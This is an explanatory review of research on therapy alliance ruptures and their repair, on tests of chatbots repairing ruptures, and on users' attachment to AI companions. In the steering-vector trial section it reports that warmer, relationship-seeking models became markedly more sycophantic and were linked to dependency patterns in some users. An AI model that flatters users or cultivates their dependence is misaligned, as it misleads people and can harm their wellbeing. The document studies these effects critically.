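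The evidence for the stages is thin. Safran and Muran tested the model on 16 sessions from eight cases, and Muran writes that he has long regretted the lack of a large replication. Other groups have found support for the stages of noticing and exploring a rupture, but in even smaller samples. The model is best read as a description of how some good repairs go, since these studies don't show that every repair needs all four stages.

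### Coding ruptures with the 3RS

The Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS) is a manual for observers coding ruptures and repairs in recorded sessions. It lists seven markers of withdrawal ruptures and seven of confrontation ruptures. The withdrawal markers are minimal responses, abstract talk, storytelling that avoids the work of therapy, denial, deference, feelings that don't match the words, and hopeless self-criticism. Four of the confrontation markers are complaints about the therapist, the activities, the arrangements (such as session length), and the lack of progress. The other three are rejecting what the therapist offers, defending oneself, and trying to control the session.

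The 3RS also lists ten strategies for repair. Suppose a woman has been keeping a panic diary. Her therapist suggests another week of it, and she says flatly, "Sure, whatever you think." The right-hand column gives an invented reply for each strategy.

| Strategy | What the therapist might say |
|---|---|
| Clarify a misunderstanding | "I didn't mean you'd been doing it wrong." |
| Change the task or goal | "Let's leave the diary and talk through one attack instead." |
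| Explain the task | "It shows us what happens just before the panic." |
| Invite thoughts and feelings about the therapy | "How was it when I brought up the diary again?" |
| Acknowledge one's own part | "I think I pushed that on you." |
| Disclose one's own experience | "I notice I'm choosing my words very carefully." |
| Link to a pattern between the two | "When I set homework, you agree and then go quiet." |
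| Link to the patient's other relationships | "Does this happen with your husband too?" |
| Validate the defensive stance | "It makes sense to be wary of more homework." |
| Redirect the patient | "Let's go back to what happened on Tuesday." |

Coders normally work in five-minute segments and rate ruptures from 1 to 5. In *Interpersonal Problems and Their Impact on Alliance Ruptures in Psychotherapy*, a 3 marks a clear, "textbook" rupture. Agreement between coders can be very high. *Mentalization-based treatment versus bona fide treatment for patients with borderline personality disorder*, a trial protocol, cites reliabilities between 0.85 and 0.98. Pinpointing when a rupture occurs is harder. In *A topological data analysis method for revealing dynamic changes in psychotherapy microprocesses*, coders rated 30-second intervals, and reliability was only 0.60 for confrontation and 0.50 for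 withdrawal.

### Whether repair helps patients

The 2011 meta-analysis by Safran and colleagues covered only three studies and 148 patients. It found a correlation of 0.24 between rupture-repair episodes and good outcomes (95 percent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.39). Catherine Eubanks, Muran and Safran published a larger meta-analysis in 2018. Their book chapter based on it, *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019), reports a correlation of 0.29 across 11 studies and 1,314 patients (0.10 to 0.47). That is about as strong as the link between outcome and the alliance itself. The interval is wider than in 2011 despite the extra patients, probably because results varied more among the newer studies.

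All three studies in the 2011 analysis looked for V-shaped episodes, in which a patient's alliance score falls sharply and then recovers. One study defined a rupture as a drop of at least one point on the Working Alliance Inventory, and a repair as a return to within a quarter of a point of the old score in three to five sessions.

This method doesn't require anyone to watch recordings, but some of the V shapes must be noise. A patient with a headache may rate everything low one week and normally the next, without any quarrel or reconciliation. The formulas for spotting a V also vary. In the studies Muran tabulates, the share of cases with a repaired rupture ranges from 15 to 81 percent.

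A more serious problem is that patients have to stay in therapy for a repair to be recorded. If someone quits the day after a quarrel, the rupture can only be counted as unrepaired, and that patient may do worse for reasons unrelated to the quarrel. As with alliance ratings, early improvement could explain part of the link between repair and outcome. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018), an independent summary of the newer meta-analysis, therefore says that the link may or may not be causal.

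The sources differ on who was in the meta-analysis's comparison group. The book chapter describes it as patients with unrepaired ruptures. Drug and Alcohol Findings describes it as patients with unresolved ruptures or none at all, and raises the possibility that a repaired rupture is better for a patient than no rupture. If the chapter is right, the meta-analysis can't test that possibility, because it leaves out patients who had no ruptures.

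Training studies come closer to an experiment. If repair helps patients, therapists who learn it should get better results. In the 2011 analysis, patients of trained therapists improved a great deal between the start and end of treatment (r = 0.65), but patients usually improve in therapy. In comparisons with control groups, the correlation between training and outcome was 0.15, or 0.11 without one unusually favourable study. The later analysis, of six studies with 276 trainees, also found a correlation of 0.11, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.30, which is consistent with either no effect or a fairly large one.

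Training might also fail because it doesn't change what therapists do. In one of the studies, from Vanderbilt University, some of the therapists' skills got worse after training. The later analysis found larger effects when the treatment was brief and closer to cognitive behavioural therapy, and when fewer patients had personality disorders. Therapy chatbots mostly offer brief treatment in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy.

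### What this predicts for chatbots

If therapists are right about repair, a helper that never strains the alliance misses a chance for change. Liz's therapist could have kept supplying questions, and the sessions would have stayed pleasant while she did with him what she did with her boyfriends. A helper can also lose the patient by straining the alliance without noticing.

The evidence for the second prediction is stronger. *Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (2010), a meta-analysis of 11 studies with 1,301 participants, found that patients with weaker alliances were more likely to drop out, with a difference of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.55). In the study of patients with personality disorders, unresolved ruptures also predicted dropout. Leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving a therapist because users don't have to cancel an appointment or disappoint anyone.

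The first prediction is based on case histories like Liz's and on the ambiguous comparison in the meta-analysis. It doesn't imply that a chatbot should provoke conflict. Muran thinks ruptures are inevitable because two people's needs will eventually clash. A language model may have no needs of its own in the conversation, but it can still cause a rupture by misunderstanding, pushing an exercise too hard or disagreeing for good reason.

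Ruptures are likely to differ by product. Therapy chatbots assign exercises, so their users will probably object mostly to tasks. Users of companion apps will probably object mostly to failures of the bond, including updates that change a character's manner. A user of a general-purpose assistant who feels misunderstood can open a new chat, so the old one may show no sign of strain.

Withdrawal should be harder for a chatbot to detect than confrontation. Angry users usually say they are angry, but withdrawn users say less, and text carries few other clues. *Withdrawal ruptures in adolescents with borderline personality disorder psychotherapy* links withdrawal to longer pauses in speech. A chatbot that receives only typed words can't tell whether a user has paused because they are hurt or because they are doing something else.

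Chatbots make it possible to test whether repair affects outcomes. When software detects a strain, developers could have the chatbot check in with a random half of users and continue the task with the rest. They could then compare how many in each group return the next week and how they feel two months later. If checking in raised the share who return from 50 to 55 percent, a study with about 1,600 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A popular service could recruit that many quickly, whereas studies of ruptures in therapy have included only dozens or hundreds of patients.

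### Naming a rupture and mending it

So far, researchers have tested language models on written scenarios. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) compared three models with 22 mental health clinicians, some still in training. The researchers adapted 21 short conversations from the 3RS manual, replacing the therapist with a chatbot. Fourteen conversations contained one rupture marker and seven contained a mixture. Each clinician read seven conversations, named the rupture, described how they would respond, and rated a reply from each model from 1 (not at all effective) to 5 (most effective).

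| | Correct broad category (of 6) | Correct specific marker (of 14) | Average rating of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 2.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 95.2% | 3.14 |
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 100% | 90.5% | 2.88 |
| Clinicians | 73.4% | 55.8% | not rated |

The models named ruptures far more accurately than the clinicians did, but the clinicians rated the models' replies 2.99 on average, almost exactly the middle of the scale. The differences between the three models' ratings could be due to chance.

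Both results can be true because the two tasks have little in common. For the naming task, Lee and colleagues took the scenarios and correct answers from the 3RS manual, and included the manual's definition of every marker in the prompt. The models therefore had to match a remark to a definition, which language models are good at. Clinicians more familiar with the 3RS identified 80 percent of broad categories correctly, compared with 64 percent for those less familiar, but more years of experience did not go with more correct answers.

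Some of the clinicians' errors may not be errors. For one scenario, the correct answer in the key was that the user was defending themselves against the chatbot, which is a type of confrontation. All seven clinicians who read it instead chose minimal response, which is a type of withdrawal. Because they all agreed, the scenario may be a poor example of its label. Clinicians also wanted information that five turns of text couldn't give them. One pointed out that short answers are a sign of disengagement in one client but normal for another.

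A good reply depends on such information much more than a label does. Clinicians most often criticized the models for acknowledging the problem and then hurrying on to a solution. They also complained that replies assumed feelings the user hadn't expressed, or sounded scripted, and one compared them to a flow chart. But several found the replies better than they had expected, or reasonable as a first move, and clinicians generally didn't think the replies would make the rupture worse.

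The test's format encouraged hasty replies. The prompt required each model to choose one strategy and write its reply in a single sentence, whereas a clinician could describe a whole sequence, such as validating the complaint, asking about it and then explaining the exercise. Fitting all of that into one sentence would make the reply sound hurried.

Another serious gap is that no one rated the clinicians' own replies, which leaves a number missing from the table. The study therefore can't show that the models repair ruptures worse than therapists do. The raters also evidently knew that a machine had written the replies, and eight of the 22 had a negative view of AI in counselling, while five had a positive one. A fairer test would mix replies by clinicians and models, give both the same length limit, and not tell the raters who wrote each reply.

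The models and clinicians also favoured different strategies. Across the 21 scenarios, ChatGPT validated the user's defensive stance ten times and invited thoughts and feelings seven times. Gemini changed the task or goal 11 times. Claude varied more, using eight of the ten strategies, most often acknowledging its own part (six times). Clinicians between them used all ten. Some of this difference arises because the models had to choose one strategy, while clinicians could combine as many as they liked. Gemini's preference could still be a problem, because immediately offering a new exercise when a user calls one pointless leaves no room to find out what was wrong with the first.

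Lee and colleagues also suggest that the models too rarely link a rupture to patterns in the user's other relationships, but other evidence suggests that models may be right to hold back from this during the rupture itself. In *Clinical Consensus Strategies to Repair Ruptures in the Therapeutic Alliance*, Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018) asked 134 therapists, nominated as experts by their peers, to rate possible responses to ruptures. The experts agreed on validating the client's experience and exploring the rupture while it was happening. They generally rated pointing out patterns as less effective at that moment, but useful in later sessions. Safran and colleagues likewise warn that frequent interpretations of this sort can do harm.

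Newer models have since succeeded all three, so the ratings may already be out of date, but the questions about the test would apply to any model.

### ALLY, a simulator with hidden feelings

Testing whether a model would detect a failed repair and try something else requires more than a single reply. In November 2026, Chai and colleagues published ALLY, a simulator in which language models play both counsellor and client through a whole session of cognitive behavioural therapy. The client has a hidden alliance state, which the counsellor has to infer from the conversation.

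Before the session, ALLY turns a written client profile into a core relationship pattern in the style of the CCRT, and then into three or four triggers. Each trigger consists of a type of counselling move, such as asking for details, with one way of making it that would hurt the client and one that wouldn't. One client is Laura, a 49-year-old daycare worker who forgot to bring a film she had promised the children and now thinks she is the worst instructor ever. She wants help with her self-criticism, but her hidden expectation is that people will treat her as inadequate and try to improve her work instead.

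The counsellor sees none of this. It gets Laura's intake form and a plan of 12 to 14 goals, running from the opening through an exercise to homework and a close. Each exchange then goes through the same loop:

1. The counsellor sends a message.
2. A language model with access to Laura's hidden profile gives the message two scores from 0 to 2. One is for how much it hurts her. The other is for how openly it deals with any strain between them.
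3. Ordinary code uses these scores to update her hidden state.
4. The client model writes Laura's reply, following instructions for that state.
5. An observer on the counsellor's side reads only the conversation, quotes its evidence, and judges whether there is no rupture, a micro rupture or a major one.
6. The counsellor continues the plan, checks in briefly or begins a repair.

The rules for the hidden state are fixed:

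| Laura's state | Effect of the counsellor's message | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Hurts slightly (1) | Micro rupture |
| Intact | Hurts clearly (2) | Major rupture |
| Micro rupture | Hurts again (1 or 2) | Major rupture |
| Micro rupture | Doesn't hurt, and at least partly responds to the strain or removes its cause | Intact |
| Major rupture | Doesn't hurt, and openly addresses the strain, or partly addresses it after changing the hurtful approach | Repairing |
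| Repairing | Hurts again (1 or 2) | Major rupture |
| Repairing | Doesn't hurt, the cause has gone or she has had a better response than she feared, and at least two harmless turns have passed | Intact |

If none of these conditions applies, the state does not change. Sympathy about Laura's problem scores 0 for repair because it doesn't address what has gone wrong between her and the counsellor. A model that responds to every sign of trouble with more warmth would therefore leave a major rupture unrepaired.

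ALLY also records how each rupture ended. A trigger starts out open, and its hurt score counts in full. If the counsellor only worked around the trigger, later hits score one point less for hurt, with a minimum of 0, so a slight hurt has no effect. If someone put a major rupture into words and the counsellor then treated Laura differently from how she feared, later hits on that trigger score 0 for hurt. Chai and colleagues intend this to represent a healing experience, but it means that after one good conversation the trigger can't hurt Laura for the rest of the session, and few people recover so completely in ten minutes.

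When the observer reports a micro rupture, the counsellor adds a one-turn check-in, such as asking whether this is what the client wants to work on. When the observer reports a major rupture, the counsellor pauses the plan and follows four steps based on Safran and Muran's stages. It draws attention to the change, explores what felt difficult, acknowledges its own part, and agrees with the client on how to continue. ALLY then rewrites the remaining plan to fit what the client has said. It normally changes how the counsellor does an exercise, and replaces the technique only if the client refuses the activity itself.

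### Laura's session

The first nine exchanges go well. Laura explains that she tried to find the children something else to do, and that she has become quiet around her colleagues. In the tenth, the counsellor begins an exercise that places her work on a scale, and asks which part of her job, such as planning activities, she would like to look at. Laura answers, "I don't know. Maybe planning activities." Her hidden state has changed to a micro rupture, but the observer reports that all is well.

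The counsellor presses on and asks what an instructor who plans well enough would be doing. "I don't know. Never mind," Laura replies, adding that she is probably just bad at this. The rupture is now major, and this time the observer notices it.

The counsellor stops the exercise, remarks that Laura stepped back and judged herself, and asks how the question felt. Laura says they seemed to be moving from how hard she is on herself to how she could do her job better. The counsellor admits that it steered her there and kept asking after she had said she wasn't sure. Laura confirms this and says she wants help with how one mistake turns into deciding that she is awful at her job. They agree to go back slowly to the day of the film, and that the counsellor will check with her before changing direction. By then her hidden state is intact again.

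ALLY keeps the scale but rewrites four goals. The scale now runs from forgetting a film to "I'm the worst instructor there", and the exercise is about how quickly she jumps from one end to the other. For homework, she agrees to make a brief mental note when she does this, because writing it down might make her dwell on it. At the end she can see the jump more clearly, though the judgement still feels true.

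This is quite convincing as a story, and it shows why repair can be more than politeness. The rupture revealed something about Laura's problem that the counsellor would have missed if she had simply described good planning. But the session was bound to turn out this way, since ALLY had given Laura the sensitivity beforehand.

### What the detection rate measures

Across 228 simulated sessions, ALLY's observer detected 57 of 59 major ruptures (96.6 percent) and 95 of 117 micro ruptures (81.2 percent) within two turns. It raised 29 false alarms in 5,635 turns without a rupture. The count of repairs included 57 major ruptures, of which 55 ended with the client's state intact. The two-turn rule is generous, since it would count Laura's micro rupture as detected even though the observer reported nothing until the rupture had become major.

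These figures show that the parts of the simulator work together as Chai and colleagues designed them to, but not how often a model would detect that a real person was hurt. The correct answer in each case is a hidden state produced by the simulator's own rules. ALLY also makes strain easy to see. In a major rupture, the client model is instructed to show strong signs taken from the 3RS and to withhold the information the counsellor asks for. A separate check sends back drafts that don't show the signs clearly enough, and one of the observer's rules treats a reply with no usable information as a sign of a major rupture. Chai and colleagues say that real clients may be subtler and that the rates shouldn't be applied to real counselling.

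ALLY's clients also have fewer ruptures than most patients. The simulator produced 176 ruptures in 228 sessions, fewer than one per session, while human observers using the 3RS found withdrawal in every real therapy session they rated.

The ratings by human therapists are more informative because they don't depend on the hidden state. Twenty licensed therapists judged 20 episodes, with five therapists per episode. On scales from 1 to 5, their ratings averaged 3.72 for the plausibility of the client's reaction, 3.52 for the repair plan and 3.54 for the counsellor's responses during the repair. Fifty-three percent of the ratings of the counsellor's responses were "appropriate" or better. These averages are somewhat above the 2.99 in the study by Lee and colleagues, but the questions and scales were different, so the gap isn't evidence that the newer system repairs ruptures better.

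Chai and colleagues also tested ALLY with parts removed. On a scale of therapy skill from 0 to 6, sessions from the full version averaged 4.84. The average fell to 4.66 without plan revision and to 4.22 without repair. This suggests that repair mattered more than plan revision, but the language model that scored the sessions had also written them. A model from another company gave similar rankings when it compared ALLY with older simulators.

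Neither study involved real users, so neither could test whether users leave when a chatbot misses a strain. ALLY's clients also have no way to leave. A real Laura could have closed the app after typing "Maybe planning activities".

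## How attachment to a chatbot grows with repeated use

If users become attached to a chatbot, leaving it should get harder over the weeks, as it does with friends and partners. Ordinary surveys are a poor way to test this because people who enjoy a chatbot keep using it and the others drop out. Researchers have to assign people to chatbots and follow them over time.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies risks from AI), ran a large study of how relationship-seeking behaviour by AI models affects users over time (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They use the term for behaviour that invites a personal relationship, such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

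### Setting the dose

The simplest way to make a model friendlier is to tell it to be friendly, but a user can undo that by asking it to behave like a tool. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list layer by layer before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

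new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. To find v, the team collected thousands of examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. If a user mentions a bad day, the model might say in one reply that it has been thinking about them, and in the other it might list ways to relax. The team then adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

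The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose internals are open to outsiders. Each participant used the model at one of five steering doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A dose of 0 left the model unchanged, positive doses made it warmer, and negative doses made it colder and more formal. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the model as more relationship-seeking as the dose increased, and its replies stayed coherent. The dose was also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models that had only been told how to behave moved by about four points.

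Higher doses also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9 percent at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6 percent at 1.5. The main trials used a narrower range of doses, but the warmer models were probably still more agreeable. The results therefore can't separate the effect of a model's friendliness from the effect of its agreeing with people.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold model

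The larger trial enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy), and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session, and the researchers contacted them again about a month later.

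Each trial randomly assigned participants a dose, topic and memory setting, but people were not randomly assigned to a trial. The comparison between warm and cold models is therefore experimental, while the comparison between one session and a month of sessions is not, even though both groups came from the same pool of volunteers.

The analysis uses a distinction from addiction research between liking (the pleasure an experience gives) and wanting (the drive to have it again). Participants rated how likeable and engaging the model was after each conversation. On Fridays they also rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." This item is the trial's main measure of separation distress. All ratings in the table run from 0 to 100, and the middle column gives the warm models' average minus the cold models' average.

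| Rating | Warm minus cold, over the month | Change with time |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 | Warm: −0.17 per session; cold: +0.19 per session |
| Helpful | +0.22 (could be chance) | No reliable change in the gap |
| Separation distress | +6.04 | +1.92 per week overall, slightly faster with warmer models |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 | −1.70 per week overall, slightly faster with warmer models |
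| More like a friend than a tool | +14.48 | No reliable change |

People's liking for the warm models faded somewhat. The warm models led the cold ones by 11 points on engagement in the first session and by 4 in the twentieth. About half of that narrowing happened because people gradually came to like the cold models more.

The 6.04-point figure for separation distress is a difference between models, not an increase over the month. Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all doses, mostly in the last week, when the conversations were about to end for good. That timing is reasonable, since on earlier Fridays participants would talk to the model again on Monday, but the late rise is weaker evidence that a bond deepened steadily. Some participants could also have been sad to lose a small job that paid £12 an hour. Pay can't explain why people with warm models were sadder, because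 everyone received the same rate.

Kirk and colleagues point out that fading excitement is normal in human relationships too, where attachment can deepen as the novelty wears off. They are worried because users also felt less understood over time, whereas we would expect people to feel more understood in a friendship that is going well.

The topic affected some outcomes more than the model's manner did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, while warm models raised reliance by only 2.71 points. The gap between topics grew from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth. Some of this gap may come from the questions. One asks whether the person wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, a wish that comes more naturally after discussing one's marriage than after discussing rail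 fares.

Memory, by contrast, had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm model still found it more personalised, so a friendly manner apparently gave them some of the impression of being known.

### A moderate dose works best

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A model that claims to have had a childhood may put people off in a similar way. The trial tested only five doses, so the exact location of the peak is unknown.

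To see where commercial models fell on this scale, the team gave 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 rate each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. The ratings rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 behaved like Llama steered at a dose of about 0.28, which is closer to the peak than unsteered Llama is. The test rated only single replies, so it doesn't show how the models behave after a month with one person.

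### Saying goodbye

People may report sadness on a questionnaire without feeling it much, so the trial ended by testing whether participants would spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI. Kirk and colleagues told them that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately for the same pay. Forty-four percent chose to say goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who finished immediately.

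Some of these goodbyes were surely politeness or curiosity. After a single session, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which implies that roughly 28 percent of people said goodbye after less than an hour with the model. The higher rate after repeated use is consistent with a growing bond, but this is one of the comparisons that was not randomized. The results for the coldest model further complicate this interpretation. Many people said goodbye to it too, and 15.8 percent felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent at other doses.

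Compared with a cold model, a month with a warm model raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 5.83 points and their belief that AI systems are conscious by 4.93 points. Neither effect was detectable a month after a single session.

### No gain in wellbeing

Participants felt 2.53 points better right after talking to a warm model, a slight advantage that shrank over the month. Their wider psychological health did not improve. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact into two scores. Warm and cold models differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 on social health, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was large enough to rule out all but small differences.

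However, this compares one chatbot with another rather than with no chatbot. The closest thing to an untreated group is the participants in the single-session trial. Compared with them, people who discussed emotional matters for a month had about the same emotional health, and people who discussed policy had slightly better emotional health. If that comparison is sound, daily talks about feelings did no direct harm but took time that people could have spent on something more useful.

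### One more person in 23

Because averages can hide a minority who react badly, Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant, one for liking and one for separation distress. Both rose in 45.2 percent of people and both fell in 18.1 percent. Liking rose while distress fell in 13.8 percent. In the remaining 23.0 percent, liking fell while distress rose, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependency may be forming.

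To express how much warm models add to this risk, the team used a figure from medicine called the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to have the bad outcome:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, an increase of roughly four percentage points (1/23). Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25 percent of people with a warm model showed the pattern, compared with 21 percent of people with a cold one. It does not mean that one user in 23 becomes dependent.

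The estimate is also uncertain. The test was one-sided, with p = 0.025, so a two-sided 95 percent interval for the added risk would run from about zero to nearly nine percentage points. The true number needed to harm could be as low as 12 or so high that the added risk hardly matters. The result is firmer for people who had both a warm model and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither. The number needed to harm for that comparison was 11 (p = 0.002), an added risk of about nine percentage points.

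"Harm" is a strong word for what the classification captures. It depends on the direction of each trend, not its size, so it includes someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose Friday sadness rose slightly, even if they never neglected their sleep, work or friends. If the finding carries over to a service with hundreds of millions of users, four extra people in a hundred would still mean millions of people.

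### The OpenAI and MIT trial

An earlier trial found less alarming results for average users, though its design makes the causes harder to identify. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal prompts, non-personal prompts or a free choice of topic.

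Emotional dependence was low, averaging 1.45 after the first week on a scale from 1 to 5 that covers distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot. People spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT, only just above the required minimum, and their daily use hardly changed over the four weeks. If most people had come to want the chatbot much more, we would expect their conversations to have grown longer.

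A minority used ChatGPT for much longer, up to 28 minutes a day on average. Heavier users ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the analysis adjusted for their starting scores. But people chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad week might have talked to ChatGPT more and seen friends less because of it.

The two trials seem to disagree about personal conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that these conversations increased reliance, while Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence with personal prompts than with a free choice of topic (a coefficient of −0.06). The comparison groups may explain this, since people with a free choice in Fang's trial could still talk about personal matters, but people assigned to UK policy in Kirk's could not. The trials also measured different things, and a person can act on a chatbot's advice without being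 upset when it is gone.

It is also puzzling that people who used the expressive voice became less dependent than people who typed, since that voice was meant to be more engaging. Text may have been warmer in practice. By an automated count, 47 percent of ChatGPT's text messages were empathetic, compared with 43 percent for the expressive voice and 29 percent for the neutral one. The analysis also adjusted for time spent, although the voices themselves led people to talk longer. If a voice makes people more dependent by getting them to talk longer, that adjustment removes part of its effect.

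Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, and so did time spent with other people. Because every group used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues can't tell whether ChatGPT or the season caused these changes.

Four weeks is a short time for an attachment to develop. The Kai trial, published in 2026, lasted three times as long, but the relationship measure it reports is an alliance rating, and a person can have a good alliance without any attachment. Both four-week trials also paid or instructed people to keep talking to the chatbot, whereas most users of companion apps chose to use them.

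### Who becomes attached

Psychologists describe adults' attachment styles on two dimensions. People high in attachment anxiety fear abandonment and want a lot of reassurance, while people high in avoidance dislike depending on others. Those low in both are called secure. If chatbots evoke the same feelings as human partners do, anxious people should become more attached to them and avoidant people less.

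Cheng and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they developed a questionnaire on attachment to AI and tested its structure with 375 people. Attachment anxiety predicted stronger attachment to AI (coefficient 0.44), and avoidance predicted weaker attachment (−0.53). Both coefficients are large for personality research. But questionnaires about AI often adapt their wording from questionnaires about people, so some of the association may come from asking similar questions twice.

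Attachment anxiety may also matter mainly for people who see the program as humanlike. Petrova (2025), in *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, describes Shupeng Heng and Ziwan Zhang's survey of 504 Chinese adults. More anxious people reported more compulsive use, and their emotional bond with the AI accounted for part of the link. But among people who rarely attributed human qualities to machines, anxiety had no significant direct link with compulsive use.

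Companion-app users look different. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 of them, mostly from online communities devoted to Replika, and asked how intimate they felt with their companion. Lonelier users felt somewhat more intimate overall (a standardised coefficient of 0.134), but this depended on attachment style:

| Attachment style | Link between loneliness and intimacy | 95% confidence interval |
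|---|---|---|
| Avoidant | 0.374 | 0.058 to 0.689 |
| High in both anxiety and avoidance | 0.262 | 0.055 to 0.468 |
| Anxious | 0.097 | −0.071 to 0.265 |
| Secure | −0.174 | about −0.37 to 0.02 |

The interval for secure users includes zero, so the paper's claim that loneliness goes with *less* intimacy for them is premature. (The table gives the lower limit as −0.65, but the text gives −0.365, which fits the estimate.) The avoidant group had only about 28 people. The paper describes dividing people at the median, yet 65 percent of the sample counted as low in anxiety and 73 percent as low in avoidance, so the cut-offs must have been somewhere else, and different cut-offs could change the pattern.

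Still, the result for avoidant users appears to contradict Cheng and colleagues, though both could be right. Avoidant people in general may have little interest in a chatbot's affection, while the few who join a Replika community may have found a form of closeness that feels safe. In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026), one avoidant student said ChatGPT might serve as a "crutch" that spared them being vulnerable with another person. The study interviewed only seven people, none of them anxiously attached, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

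Young people seem more likely to try a chatbot for company, while older people who use one may become closer to it. Before the larger trial by Kirk and colleagues began, a third of participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. The odds fell by about 2 percent with each year of age, so a 60-year-old's odds were less than half a 20-year-old's. Among the companion users whom Ciriello and colleagues surveyed, however, older people felt more intimate with the chatbot, by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale for every 30 years of age. Older participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial also became more dependent. In the Replika sample, selection could explain the result, because a 65-year-old who joins an online forum about an AI companion is likely to be unusually keen on it.

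The evidence linking chatbot use to loneliness is weaker than public debate suggests. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion-chatbot users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Time spent is also a crude measure of attachment. Two people could each chat for an hour a night, one because she enjoys writing stories with a character and the other because he can't sleep until the chatbot has reassured him.

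Nearly all of these findings come from surveys that questioned people only once. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) notes that such surveys can't show whether distress came before or after the AI use. A single event, such as a divorce, could also cause loneliness, fear of abandonment and nightly talks with Replika.

A better study would measure attachment style before giving people a chatbot, and the OpenAI and MIT trial did something like this. People with a stronger tendency to attach to others were lonelier after four weeks, but the paper does not list that tendency among the traits that predicted dependence on ChatGPT. Trust in the chatbot did predict dependence, although participants rated their trust only at the end. The analysis was exploratory and used a different attachment scale from the surveys, so it doesn't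 refute them, but it is a reason not to treat attachment anxiety as an established cause.

### Is it really attachment?

Estimates of how many people are attached to chatbots depend on which behaviours researchers count. Silicon Canals, an online magazine, describes a 2026 survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States in which at least a third reported some attachment-related behaviour toward a chatbot. These behaviours included missing the chatbot after time away and addressing it politely. People are also polite to strangers, so politeness is weak evidence of attachment.

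Other questionnaires mix attachment with addiction. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) measured dependence among 666 Chinese users with six indicators, including loss of control, feeling understood and spending less time talking to people offline. Someone could feel deeply understood without losing control, and a combined score would hide the difference. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a 2026 scoping review, found that only three of the eight studies of emotional dependence on AI measured it as an emotional relationship. The other five used frameworks from addiction research, even though they were examining something closer to attachment.

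Julian De Freitas, who studies consumer psychology at Harvard Business School, argues in a May 2026 working paper that attachment is the right concept for users' bonds with AI companions. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises the paper in *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. He finds evidence in companion-app users of all four functions by which psychologists recognise attachment, from seeking closeness to using the figure as a secure base. He also calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine features not found together in any other target of attachment. A companion app answers at any hour, affirms the user and hardly ever rejects anyone, whereas celebrities don't reply and friends are sometimes asleep or annoyed. It can also appear to need care, so users may feel responsible for it as well as comforted by it.

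His best evidence concerns companion apps. In one study he cites, Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. That lower ranking fits the trials, in which most people still saw the model as more of a tool than a friend.

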